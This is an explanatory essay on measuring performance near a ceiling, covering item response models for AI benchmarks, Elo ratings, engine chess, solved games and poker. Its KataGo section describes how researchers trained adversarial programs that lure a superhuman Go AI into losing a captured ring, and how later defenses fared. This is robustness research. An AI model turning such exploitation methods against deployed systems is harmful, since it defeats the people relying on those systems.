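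Warm's method needs no opinion about the test-takers, but Bechger and Partchev show that it works in the same way as a particular prior, the Jeffreys prior. They also show that for equally difficult items it gives exactly the half-count correction described in the last section. Warm rejected the comparison because a Bayesian would keep the same prior when the same people took a different test, whereas his weight depends only on the test. But this dependence is a problem for perfect scorers. A person who gets all 100 items of difficulty 0 right receives an ability estimate of 5.30. If the same person then takes a test of 100 items of difficulty 3 and gets them all right, the estimate from that test is 8.30.

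### Comparisons that do not depend on the items

All this seems to conflict with Rasch's view that a comparison between two people should not depend on which items they answered. He showed that his model meets this requirement. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, he looks at cases where exactly one of two people gets an item right. The item's difficulty cancels out, and the chance that the first person was the one who got it right is ξ₁/(ξ₁+ξ₂), where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are their abilities on the odds scale.

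For example, suppose that Clara's odds of success are four times David's on every item. When only one of them succeeds, it is Clara 80 percent of the time, whether the item is easy or hard. But how often only one succeeds depends on the item. If their odds are 8 and 2, this happens 37 percent of the time. On an item ten times as easy, with odds of 80 and 20, it happens 6 percent of the time. On an item a thousand times as easy as the first, it happens about once in 1,600 tries, so collecting ten such results would take around 16,000 items.

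In the Rasch model, an easy test and a hard test estimate the same difference between two people, but with very different precision. Rasch notes that comparing two people this way does not work in practice, because tests usually have too few items. In his 1964 lectures, he adds that people who get everything right, or everything wrong, contribute nothing to estimates of how the items differ in difficulty. Systems with perfect scores on a benchmark would therefore provide no evidence of how much harder its hardest items are than its easiest.

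### Item response models in AI testing

Researchers now use these models to evaluate AI systems, often to save money by asking fewer questions. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a similar curve but treats each benchmark as a single item. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6,612 versions of language models, saved at different stages of training, on 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They used some of these versions to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. They then estimated the abilities of the rest adaptively, with 50 questions per benchmark, and predicted which training data would produce the best larger model.

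The predictions matched or beat those of conventional methods on seven of the benchmarks and failed on the other three, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). Truong and colleagues compared the information curves of these two with that of ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions on which the method worked well.

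| Benchmark | Spread of difficulty | Spread of discrimination | Information curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.19 | 0.14 | low and flat |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 0.30 | low and flat |
| ARC Challenge | 0.55 | 0.61 | clear peak |

The spreads are standard deviations. Truong and colleagues attribute the low curves to items that are too much alike, but the formula for test information suggests that the items discriminate weakly. If a hundred identical items all discriminated well, the information curve would have a tall, narrow peak at their difficulty instead of being low everywhere. Either way, the benchmark failed to separate these models for some reason other than a ceiling effect, since none of them had more than a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

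Easy questions were sometimes very informative in the same study. Using abilities estimated from the easier half of a benchmark, Truong and colleagues could predict how performance on the harder half would grow with training. One reason is that they used the probability a model assigned to the correct option, as well as whether its answer was right. That probability can keep rising after the model has started to choose the correct option. In a simulation with 100 questions, two test-takers were enough to estimate difficulty accurately from these probabilities, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64.

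The simulation added random errors of about one percentage point to the success probabilities. A test-taker 6 logits above an item's difficulty has a success probability only a quarter of a percentage point below 100 percent, so errors of that size would hide any further improvement.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score means little without an explicit theory of what it measures, and their results show that the choice of measurement model changes the conclusion drawn from a given accuracy. They tested seven open models on eight tasks. One small Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier. Jo and Wilson add that two models with equal accuracy on the same test can also have different abilities if they failed items with different discriminations,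 which follows from Birnbaum's weighting. This weighting cannot separate two perfect scorers, because they answered exactly the same items correctly.

### Whether AI errors fit the model

Most applications of item response theory assume that one number describes a test-taker's ability and that, given that ability, mistakes on different items are independent. Jo and Wilson say that current AI systems systematically violate the second assumption. Rewording a question, reordering the options or adjusting a setting such as the sampling temperature (which controls how random the outputs are) can shift a model's performance in a consistent direction. 100 items then contain less information than the standard error formula implies. If they came in 50 pairs that a model always got right or wrong together, the true standard error would be about 1.4 times the calculated one.

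To evaluate such models, Jo and Wilson ask each question in several wordings and treat the wordings as a cluster, which widens the margin of error to account for the dependence between answers to the same question. This works if the effects of rewording average out to zero, which they acknowledge they have to assume.

Truong and colleagues use data to defend the idea of a single ability. Models rank in much the same order on most of their ten benchmarks, with BoolQ the main exception. The correlation between abilities estimated from ARC Challenge and from its easier companion, ARC Easy, is 0.99. The correlation between two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is weaker, at 0.80, and is based on only 12 models.

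The high correlations came from models ranging from 4 million to a billion parameters. They are good evidence that one scale can describe models that differ this much, but much weaker evidence that it can describe leading systems that are close together. Rasch observed that in his model, the correlations between items come mainly from differences in ability among the people tested, and disappear if everyone is equally able. Among systems of similar overall ability, the remaining differences could easily lie in separate skills. The theory can allow for this by giving each test-taker several abilities, but then the test needs hard items for each ability.

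Jo and Wilson also describe models that represent ability as a checklist of skills, each either mastered or not. In these models, a test-taker who has mastered every skill cannot improve further, and any remaining mistakes are slips. In item response theory, ability has no upper limit. A perfect score is compatible with both views of ability, so choosing between them requires evidence from outside the test.

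## Elo ratings and other scales built from wins

Rating systems estimate players' abilities from their results against each other. Stronger opponents make the test harder, so nobody has to write new questions. The scale has no upper limit, but the ability it measures may have one, because many games have a best possible way to play.

### One model on two scales

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, gives each player a positive number called a strength. If two players have strengths s₁ and s₂, the first player's chance of winning is

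P = s₁/(s₁ + s₂).

A player with a strength of 3 beats a player with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent.

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), a paper on the website of the international chess federation FIDE, gives the usual modern formula. A player with a rating of R₁ who meets a player with a rating of R₂ has an expected score of

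E = 1/(1 + 10^((R₂−R₁)/400)).

The expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. In a game without draws, setting each strength to s = 10^(R/400) makes the strength formula and the rating formula equivalent. A rating is therefore a scaled logarithm of strength, and a gap of about 174 rating points equals one logit.

| Expected score | Odds | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
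| 64% | 1.8 | 100 |
| 76% | 3.2 | 200 |
| 91% | 10 | 400 |
| 99% | 99 | 798 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1,200 |

FIDE still uses Elo's original table, which follows the bell curve instead of the logistic curve. In that table, a score of 99 percent corresponds to a rating gap of 677 points. A perfect score would correspond to an infinite gap on either curve, so FIDE counts it as 800 points by convention.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S−E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant, 10 for top players. A top player with an expected score of 0.99 gains 0.1 points for a win and loses 9.9 for a defeat, so 99 wins and one defeat roughly cancel out. Continuing to beat the same weak opponents at that rate therefore does not raise the player's rating.

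### Gaps too wide for a direct match

A player rated 1,200 Elo points above an opponent should lose about one game in 1,000. A match of 100 games between them would probably end 100 to 0, which gives only a lower limit on the rating gap.

A chain of intermediate opponents can measure such gaps. Suppose Ava beats Bruno, Bruno beats Chen and Chen beats Dina, each in ten games out of eleven. Each of these win rates implies a gap of 400 points, so Ava is 1,200 points above Dina even if the two have never met. The chain also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of games. With 3,000 games divided equally among the three pairs, the standard error of the total gap is about 33 points. If Ava and Dina played all 3,000 games against each other, Dina would win about three and the standard error would be about 100 points.

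This works only if the gaps add up. If Ava scores 76 percent against Bruno and Bruno scores 76 percent against Chen, the formula requires Ava to score 91 percent against Chen. If the real figure were 80 percent, the ratings would still put the players in the right order, but the distances between them would be wrong. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo misrepresents some simple games of this kind. The paper's alternative rating system predicted the results of real games significantly better than Elo.

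### The rating of a perfect player

The Elo formula sets no maximum rating. A new player who beat the current champion in ten games out of eleven would enter the list 400 points higher. But ratings can keep rising this way only if each champion loses to the next. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, a champion who plays well enough will stop losing.

Suppose a near-perfect engine (a chess-playing program) draws 98 percent of its games against a perfect player and loses the other 2 percent. Elo counts a draw as half a win for each side, so the perfect player scores 0.98/2 + 0.02 = 0.51 and the engine scores 0.49. The rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.51/0.49), or 7 points. If the engine lost 10 percent of the games and drew the rest, the gap would be 35 points. Even though the perfect player wins every decisive game, the gaps are small because most games are draws, which count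 equally for both sides.

The Elo gap between a perfect chess player and one who moves at random is finite. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves in a game, the random player has at least a (1/35)⁴⁰ chance of playing a whole game without a mistake and drawing. That puts the perfect player at most about 25,000 points higher. The perfect player's rating would be infinite only in a pool where it was certain to win every game.

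The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from a seminar on measuring chess skill, gives a much tighter bound on the rating of perfect play. The instructor calls a strategy "top-class" if it can expect at least a quarter of the points against every possible opponent, and thinks the best engines plausibly qualify if they randomize their moves a little. Without randomness, an opponent who knew the engine in advance could steer toward positions where it makes mistakes. A score of 25 percent corresponds to a gap of 191 points, so if Stockfish 17, a recent version of the strongest engine, is top-class, perfect play is no higher than the 3800s on the usual scale. The instructor gives 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range.

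Extrapolating from weaker players gives much less consistent results. The instructor plotted players' ratings against the quality of their moves, as judged by an engine, and extended the line to perfect play. Defining perfect play as zero average error gave a rating of 3193 with data from late 2024, lower than existing engines' ratings. Defining it as 100 percent agreement with the judging engine's top-ranked move gave more than 5000. The judging engine itself played at a strength of only about 3100 to 3200, so its evaluations were a poor standard for measuring play above that level.

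Other estimates are in the same range as the instructor's but have weaker support. The engine tester Frank Quisinsky, in *Max. possible Elo with an balanced book, error-bar ... some logical things!*, arrives at 3750 to 3800 by estimating how often much weaker engines could still draw against perfect play from balanced openings. The chess journalist Frederic Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit at about 4000. His reason, that a strong enough player can always hold the draw, is a good one for expecting a limit but doesn't show where it is.

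Perfect play might not earn the highest rating. The programmer H. G. Muller points out in a reply to Quisinsky that a player who sets risky traps could win more games against a pool of fallible engines than a perfect player. A perfect player never turns a draw into a loss, but in a drawn position it may choose a dull move over one that gives a weak opponent many chances to go wrong.

### Draws at the top of computer chess

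Top chess engines draw so often that their ratings are close together. If two engines draw 93 percent of their games and one wins all the rest, the winner scores 53.5 percent, which is a lead of only 24 Elo points. On an April 2025 rating list that a forum user posted in *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), the top two engines were 14 points apart, with margins of error of 14 to 17 points. They had drawn about three quarters of their games against all opponents.

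Engine testers therefore often start games from positions that already favor White, and have each pair of engines play every position twice, once with each color. The forum user Modern Times, in *COMPLETED*, tried this because about 93 percent of the games in a tournament on the same forum were ending in draws. Of the 728 games among 14 engines, 58.2 percent were draws, White won 303, and Black won one.

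Starting positions, like test items, have to be difficult to the right degree. If White's advantage is too small, both games in a pair end in draws, and if it is too large, each engine wins once, so the pair is tied either way. Stefan Pohl, who compiles widely used sets of unbalanced openings, warns that a draw rate below 45 percent will shrink the rating gaps. *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* reports a Stockfish user's experiment in which one copy of the engine played 1,000 games against another that could search only half as many positions per move. The stronger copy won 416, drew 462 and lost 122. It lost one of the two games in roughly a quarter of the openings, despite searching twice as many positions.

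Even with ideal openings, the Elo gap between two engines is limited. When Black almost never wins, a strong engine can normally do no better than win with White and draw with Black. This gives it a score of 75 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points.

These methods still separate the leaders. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) chooses the openings for its finals and has the engines play each one from both sides. According to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), 47 percent of the games in that season's final were draws. Stockfish won its 12th consecutive season title in 2026 by beating an engine called Reckless in the final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. A user reports in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) that the score was 59 to 41, which is equivalent to a gap of 63 Elo points.

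How testers count ties also affects how large an improvement looks. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 rating points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. A gain of 44 points means a score of 56 percent against the older version. But if the developers discarded the tied pairs and treated each remaining pair as one game, odds of 3 to 1 would make the gap 191 points.

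So the engines can still improve, even though they would nearly always draw from the normal starting position. Whether this counts as getting better at chess depends partly on whether chess includes positions that neither engine would choose to play.

### What a rating depends on

The zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary, as it is in the Rasch model, so ratings from separate pools are not comparable. For example, in April 2018 the American player Tatev Abrahamyan had a FIDE rating of 2366 and a US Chess Federation rating of 2473.

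The choice of opponents can reverse the ranking of two engines. In the thread that Quisinsky started, a forum member quotes an experiment in which different versions of Stockfish played weakened copies of themselves. Stockfish 10 was better than Stockfish 11 at exploiting its own weakened copies, so it got the higher rating. But Stockfish 11 beat Stockfish 10 in direct matches with equal search.

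Luck compresses ratings, as draws do. If a coin toss decided half of all chess games, a player who won every game decided by skill would score 75 percent and be only 191 points ahead. Longer matches have the opposite effect. A player who wins 60 percent of single games, a gap of 70 points, would win 73 percent of best-of-nine matches, a gap of 176 points. The players' skills are the same in both formats, so a 100-point gap need not represent the same difference in skill across games or formats.

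Elo ratings fail most seriously when there are cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. If three players each always made a different one of these choices, they would all get the same rating, and the formula would predict an even chance in matches whose results were certain. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites evidence of cycles among Go programs and in human chess games.

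It also shows that near-copies of a player can distort the ratings. If a second scissors player joins the other three and everyone plays everyone else once, rock wins two of its three games and paper wins only one. Rock now has the highest rating and paper the lowest, although no player has become better or worse.

### The superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether cycles persist among very strong players, which should have fewer weaknesses to exploit. They used KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies,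 but during the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches before it moves, and at this setting KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

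It did this by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

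The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. By the Elo formula, its result against KataGo at 4,096 visits puts it 623 points above KataGo. Its losses to amateurs put it far below them, and they are far below KataGo, so no single rating can fit both results.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but training it further restored much of its success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the developers' later versions and two defended systems they built themselves. They trained one by alternating between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds, and built the other with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network. Newly trained adversaries beat all of these systems. The table combines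 results from both papers with one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research group behind much of this work. The adversaries differ from row to row.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
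| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defense | 65,536 | 42% |

The defenses generally reduced how often attackers won, and more search usually reduced it further. But a high rating shows only that a player does well against the opponents it has faced. KataGo's rating against ordinary players did not reveal that its 2022 version would score only 2.7 percent against the adversary at 4,096 visits, far below the 25 percent that the Buffalo definition of a top-class player requires against every opponent.

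Chess engines may not have a similar weakness, since Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But the bound of 200 points above Stockfish depends on an assumption about all possible opponents, and the same assumption would have seemed reasonable for KataGo.

### From beating experts to ranking models

Comparisons can also produce ratings for work that isn't ordinarily won or lost, such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Graders compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI published the benchmark, the best models were approaching the experts in quality, and performance was rising roughly linearly over time.

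Comparing models with each other avoids the cap on a win rate against experts. Artificial Analysis has done this with GDPval tasks to compute Elo ratings. Suppose one model beats the experts on 97 percent of 220 tasks and another on 99 percent. The Elo formula puts the second model 194 points ahead, but the two models have only about nine losses in total, so the standard error of the gap is about 136 points. If the gap is real and results against experts predict results between models, the second model should win about 75 percent of direct comparisons with the first. Comparing the two directly on the same 220 tasks would reduce the standard error to about 27 points.

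The way ties are counted affects such conversions. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, counts a tie with the expert as a success. A model that tied on every task would have a success rate of 100 percent, but its Elo rating would equal the experts'.

The judge's errors can also limit how large a lead a model can have. *Joules-to-GDP* used a Gemini model as the judge, and its decisions matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72 percent. If a judge picked the better work 72 percent of the time and erred at random otherwise, even a model that was always better would win only 72 percent of comparisons, so its Elo lead could not exceed about 164 points. Real judges probably err less when the difference in quality is large, which would raise the limit. The agreement rate is also uncertain. With only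 32 comparisons, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 84 percent.

Public preference leaderboards use the same mathematics. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and the operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. These ratings have no formal maximum, but they measure what voters like, so a model can earn a higher rating through length, flattery or neat formatting if voters prefer answers with those qualities.

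Easy prompts shrink the rating gaps between strong models. Suppose one model wins 76 percent of votes against another on hard prompts, a lead of 200 points, but both answer easy prompts equally well and voters choose between them at random. If half of all prompts are easy, the better model wins 63 percent of votes overall, and its lead shrinks to 92 points. The gap would widen if users asked harder questions.

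Selective publication pushes ratings up. If a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Collecting new votes on the chosen version and ignoring the old ones would remove this bias.

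## Measuring distance from perfect play or a proven optimum

Ratings based on wins compare players with each other, so they cannot show how far the best player is from perfect play. For some games and problems, researchers have worked out the best possible result. Testers can then count a player's mistakes directly, and a count of zero means the player performed perfectly on the test.

### Solved games

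The game-theoretic value of a game is the result when neither player makes a mistake. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) distinguish three levels of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value is known but a strategy for achieving it is not. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, the first player can always win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. A weakly solved game also has a known strategy that achieves the value from the starting position. In a strongly solved game, the best result is known for every position that can arise.

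Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved the game, proving that perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw. They worked backward from the end of the game to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until every line needed for the proof led to a known result. The forward search covered only about 10¹⁴ positions, because once one reply guarantees a player at least a draw, the proof can ignore that player's other replies.

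Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, showed that Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw under perfect play, as human experts had predicted. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.

A weak solution covers only the positions that can arise when one side follows the solution. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but it might miss a win if the opponent blunders. The checkers proof has the same limitation. Testers need a strong solution to grade every move a player makes.

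### Marking every move

Awari is a board game of African origin in which players capture stones. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) computed the best moves in all 889 billion positions of the game and used them to grade eight games from the 2000 Computer Olympiad. The two programs that played, Marvin and Softwari, were world-class, and experts had expected them to play almost optimally. Marvin chose a correct move 82 percent of the time and Softwari 87 percent. Each lost about a quarter of a stone per move, and Romein and Bal estimated that either would lose to a perfect player by about 27 to 21.

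Marvin won the match 4.5 to 3.5 even though it made mistakes more often than its opponent, and it won the last game despite making 13 wrong moves. The close score showed that the programs were about equally strong, but people could easily have mistaken it for evidence that both played almost perfectly.

Nobody has solved chess, but databases called endgame tablebases contain the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela's neural network suggests moves, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Haque and colleagues tested an early and a late version of the network, each both without search and with 400 simulated continuations per move. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a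 draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out positions where every move leads to the same result.

The table adds up their counts for six types of four-piece endgame, with 20.6 million positions in all.

| Version of Leela | Mistakes | Accuracy | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early network, no search | 2,061,880 | 90.0% | 1.0 |
| Early network, with search | 171,936 | 99.17% | 2.1 |
| Late network, no search | 47,581 | 99.77% | 2.6 |
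| Late network, with search | 714 | 99.9965% | 4.5 |

Adding search to the late network raised its accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point but removed 98.5 percent of its mistakes. Small differences near 100 percent are more reliable here than on most tests because the answer key is exact and the test includes every relevant position of these types, so there is no sampling error.

Haque and colleagues also tested three types of three-piece endgame. The late network with search made no mistakes in any of the 54,031 positions. This narrow task has no harder questions, so the perfect score shows complete ability at it, whereas a perfect score usually gives only a lower limit on ability.

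However, it is complete only under their definition of a mistake, which counts any move that preserves a win as correct, even if it delays checkmate. An engine could in principle make only correct moves and never finish the game. Haque and colleagues leave this for future work, including how often the engine would reach the draw allowed after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

The average also depends on the mix of positions. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines without search on endgames with up to five pieces, setting both to a rating of 2850. Stockfish erred in 1.67 percent of drawn positions overall and Leela in 1.07 percent. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, the rates were 9.6 and 4.6 percent. Some of the mistakes were ones few human players would make. When Stockfish had a queen and rook against a pawn,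 87 percent of its mistakes in won positions came when it was attacking that pawn.

Exact solvers can handle certain Go endgames that break up into separate small battles. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used one to test KataGo, the superhuman Go program from the last section that lost to an adversary. On 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, KataGo's strong network with a small search found a winning move 16.2 times on average. As the search increased to about 1,000 times that size, the success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo missed the only winning move even after more than 200,000 visits.

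Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from winning positions in two easier sets. KataGo kept the win in 90.8 percent of games in one set and in all games in the other. These results show that a program can be far better than any human and still lose from a winning position. Because the endgames were specially constructed, the results do not show how often KataGo errs in ordinary games.

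### Perfect play as the zero point

The zero point of an Elo scale is normally arbitrary, but perfect play is a natural choice where it is available. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made this choice for Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, sizes at which the program MoHex can play perfectly. Jones trained about 200 neural networks, saved 2,800 versions of them during training and had every pair play 1,024 games. Jones then used matches between the best versions and MoHex to set perfect play at zero, with weaker players below it.

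Ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute until they reached zero, the rating of perfect play, and then levelled off. On a chart without the zero line, the training method would seem to have stopped working. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven and widened the gap between random and perfect play by hundreds of points, so the range of skill that can be measured depends on the size of the board.

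*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling for Connect Four and Pentago. Trends like these help with planning, but extending the Hex trend past zero would predict ratings that no player can reach.

A small gap on this scale can represent frequent mistakes. Jones describes a rating of −50 as almost equal to perfect play. By the Elo formula, an agent with that rating would score 43 percent against a perfect opponent if each moved first in half of the games. The perfect opponent wins every game it starts, so the agent must win about 86 percent of the games it starts. It therefore loses about one in seven of those games, despite starting from a winning position.

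### Exploitability in poker

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and the deal is random, so even a perfect player loses many hands. The best strategy also has to vary its bets unpredictably. Researchers measure a strategy's quality by its exploitability, which is how far its average winnings fall below the game's value against an opponent that always makes the best reply. A strategy with an exploitability of zero cannot lose in the long run if the players take turns as dealer.

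In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed Cepheus, a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They first announced it in 2015. Its exploitability, the average amount it would lose to the best possible counter-strategy, is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

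Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" because nobody could reliably detect an error that small in a lifetime. An ideal opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Single-hand results have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over 61 million hands has a standard error of about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. With a true advantage of one thousandth of a big blind per hand, the ideal opponent would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

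They also compared earlier programs by exploitability and by losses to Cepheus, both measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version did, but a worst-case opponent could win far more from the 2009 version. A match against a nearly perfect player may not reveal such weaknesses, because Cepheus plays the same safe strategy against everyone rather than adjusting to exploit an opponent's errors.

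Nobody can compute a program's worst case in full-size chess or Go. Training an adversary against the program, as researchers did with KataGo, shows that it can lose at least as badly as it loses to that adversary. If the adversary fails, a better one might still succeed.

### A stronger engine in place of the truth

Most chess positions have not been solved, so analysts have to judge moves with a strong engine. A common measure is average centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. The loss from a move is the engine's evaluation of the best move minus its evaluation of the move played. This method gives a measurement for every move instead of one result per game, and it does not depend on the opponent's strength.

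Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, convert such losses into an estimate of playing strength. The blog post *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) gives the central formula. A move that loses δ, after some scaling, has the weight

u = exp(−(δ/s)^c),

and a lower weight means that the player is less likely to choose the move. The sensitivity s describes how well a player notices small differences in value, and lower is better. The consistency c describes how well the player avoids large mistakes, and higher is better. For example, with c = 0.5 and s = 0.1, a move that loses 0.4 pawns has a weight of 0.14. For a player with s = 0.05, its weight is 0.06.

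Analysts estimate s and c from games between players of known rating. They can then estimate s and c from anyone's moves and look up the matching rating. According to *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, the current model has a third parameter related to depth of thinking and was trained on in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players rated 1025 to 2825.

The method assumes that the engine is better than the players it judges. Slides for a talk on *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* put the necessary lead at 200 to 400 Elo points. An engine with that lead is easy to find for human players, but none exists for the strongest engine. If the judging engine picks a wrong move in 5 percent of positions, a perfect player will appear to err in all of those positions, and a copy of the engine will get a perfect score.

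In one endgame that Haque and colleagues examined, for example, two king moves win and a third only draws, but Leela's network rated the drawing move highest. Leela still ranked that move first until its search reached about 12,000 simulations. Scoring players against a smaller Leela search would have penalized a player who found the win and given full credit to one who chose the draw. The same problem contributed to the inconsistent estimates of a perfect player's rating in the last section.

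Centipawn loss also penalizes moves that do not affect the result. A move that reduces an advantage from nine pawns to six counts as a loss of 300 centipawns, but the player may be just as certain to win. So even with flawless evaluations, a player could have a large average loss without ever giving away a win or a draw.

### An expected optimum that was wrong

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about n³ multiplications by the standard method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that researchers had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

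Many researchers expected the true exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) presented 2 as the goal, and the magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) still described n² as the lowest possible value.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable for matrix multiplication. Several mathematicians have since re-proved or extended the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete method. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

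The 2024 record of 2.371 looks better measured against an optimum of 2.25 than against 2. Researchers had covered 84 percent of the distance from 3 rather than 63 percent, with 0.121 left to gain rather than 0.371. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, the possible speedup falls from a factor of about 170 to about 5.

In 2024 the exponent had been proven only to be at least 2 and at most about 2.371, so the possible improvement ranged from zero to about 0.371. Treating 2 as the optimum meant measuring distance from a value that was expected but not proven. A proven limit on one method does not establish the optimum either. Before the November proof, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam had shown that 9/4 was the best that one kind of argument could give, which left open whether a different approach could beat it.

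The optimum also applies only to the exponent, which describes how the work grows for very large matrices. The theorem gives a lower bound of three multiplications for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices, while Strassen's method uses seven. Maier notes that the result would not change practical computing. The theorem does not rule out methods with smaller constant factors or less data movement, so programmers can still look for them.

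### Tasks limited by chance

On some tasks, the best possible score is below 100 percent because the available information does not determine the answer. The irreducible error is the error rate of an ideal predictor. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. Based on their records, half have a 90 percent chance of returning and half have a 40 percent chance. The best rule predicts that everyone in the first group will return and nobody in the second will. It is right 90 percent of the time in the first group and 60 percent in the second, so its accuracy is 75 percent and the irreducible error is 25 percent.

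A higher score on a small test would be luck. With 100 patients, the standard error of the ideal predictor's score is about 4 percentage points, so its score would often vary between 67 and 83 percent. A developer who kept adjusting a model until it scored 83 percent would probably be fitting it to chance features of those 100 patients.

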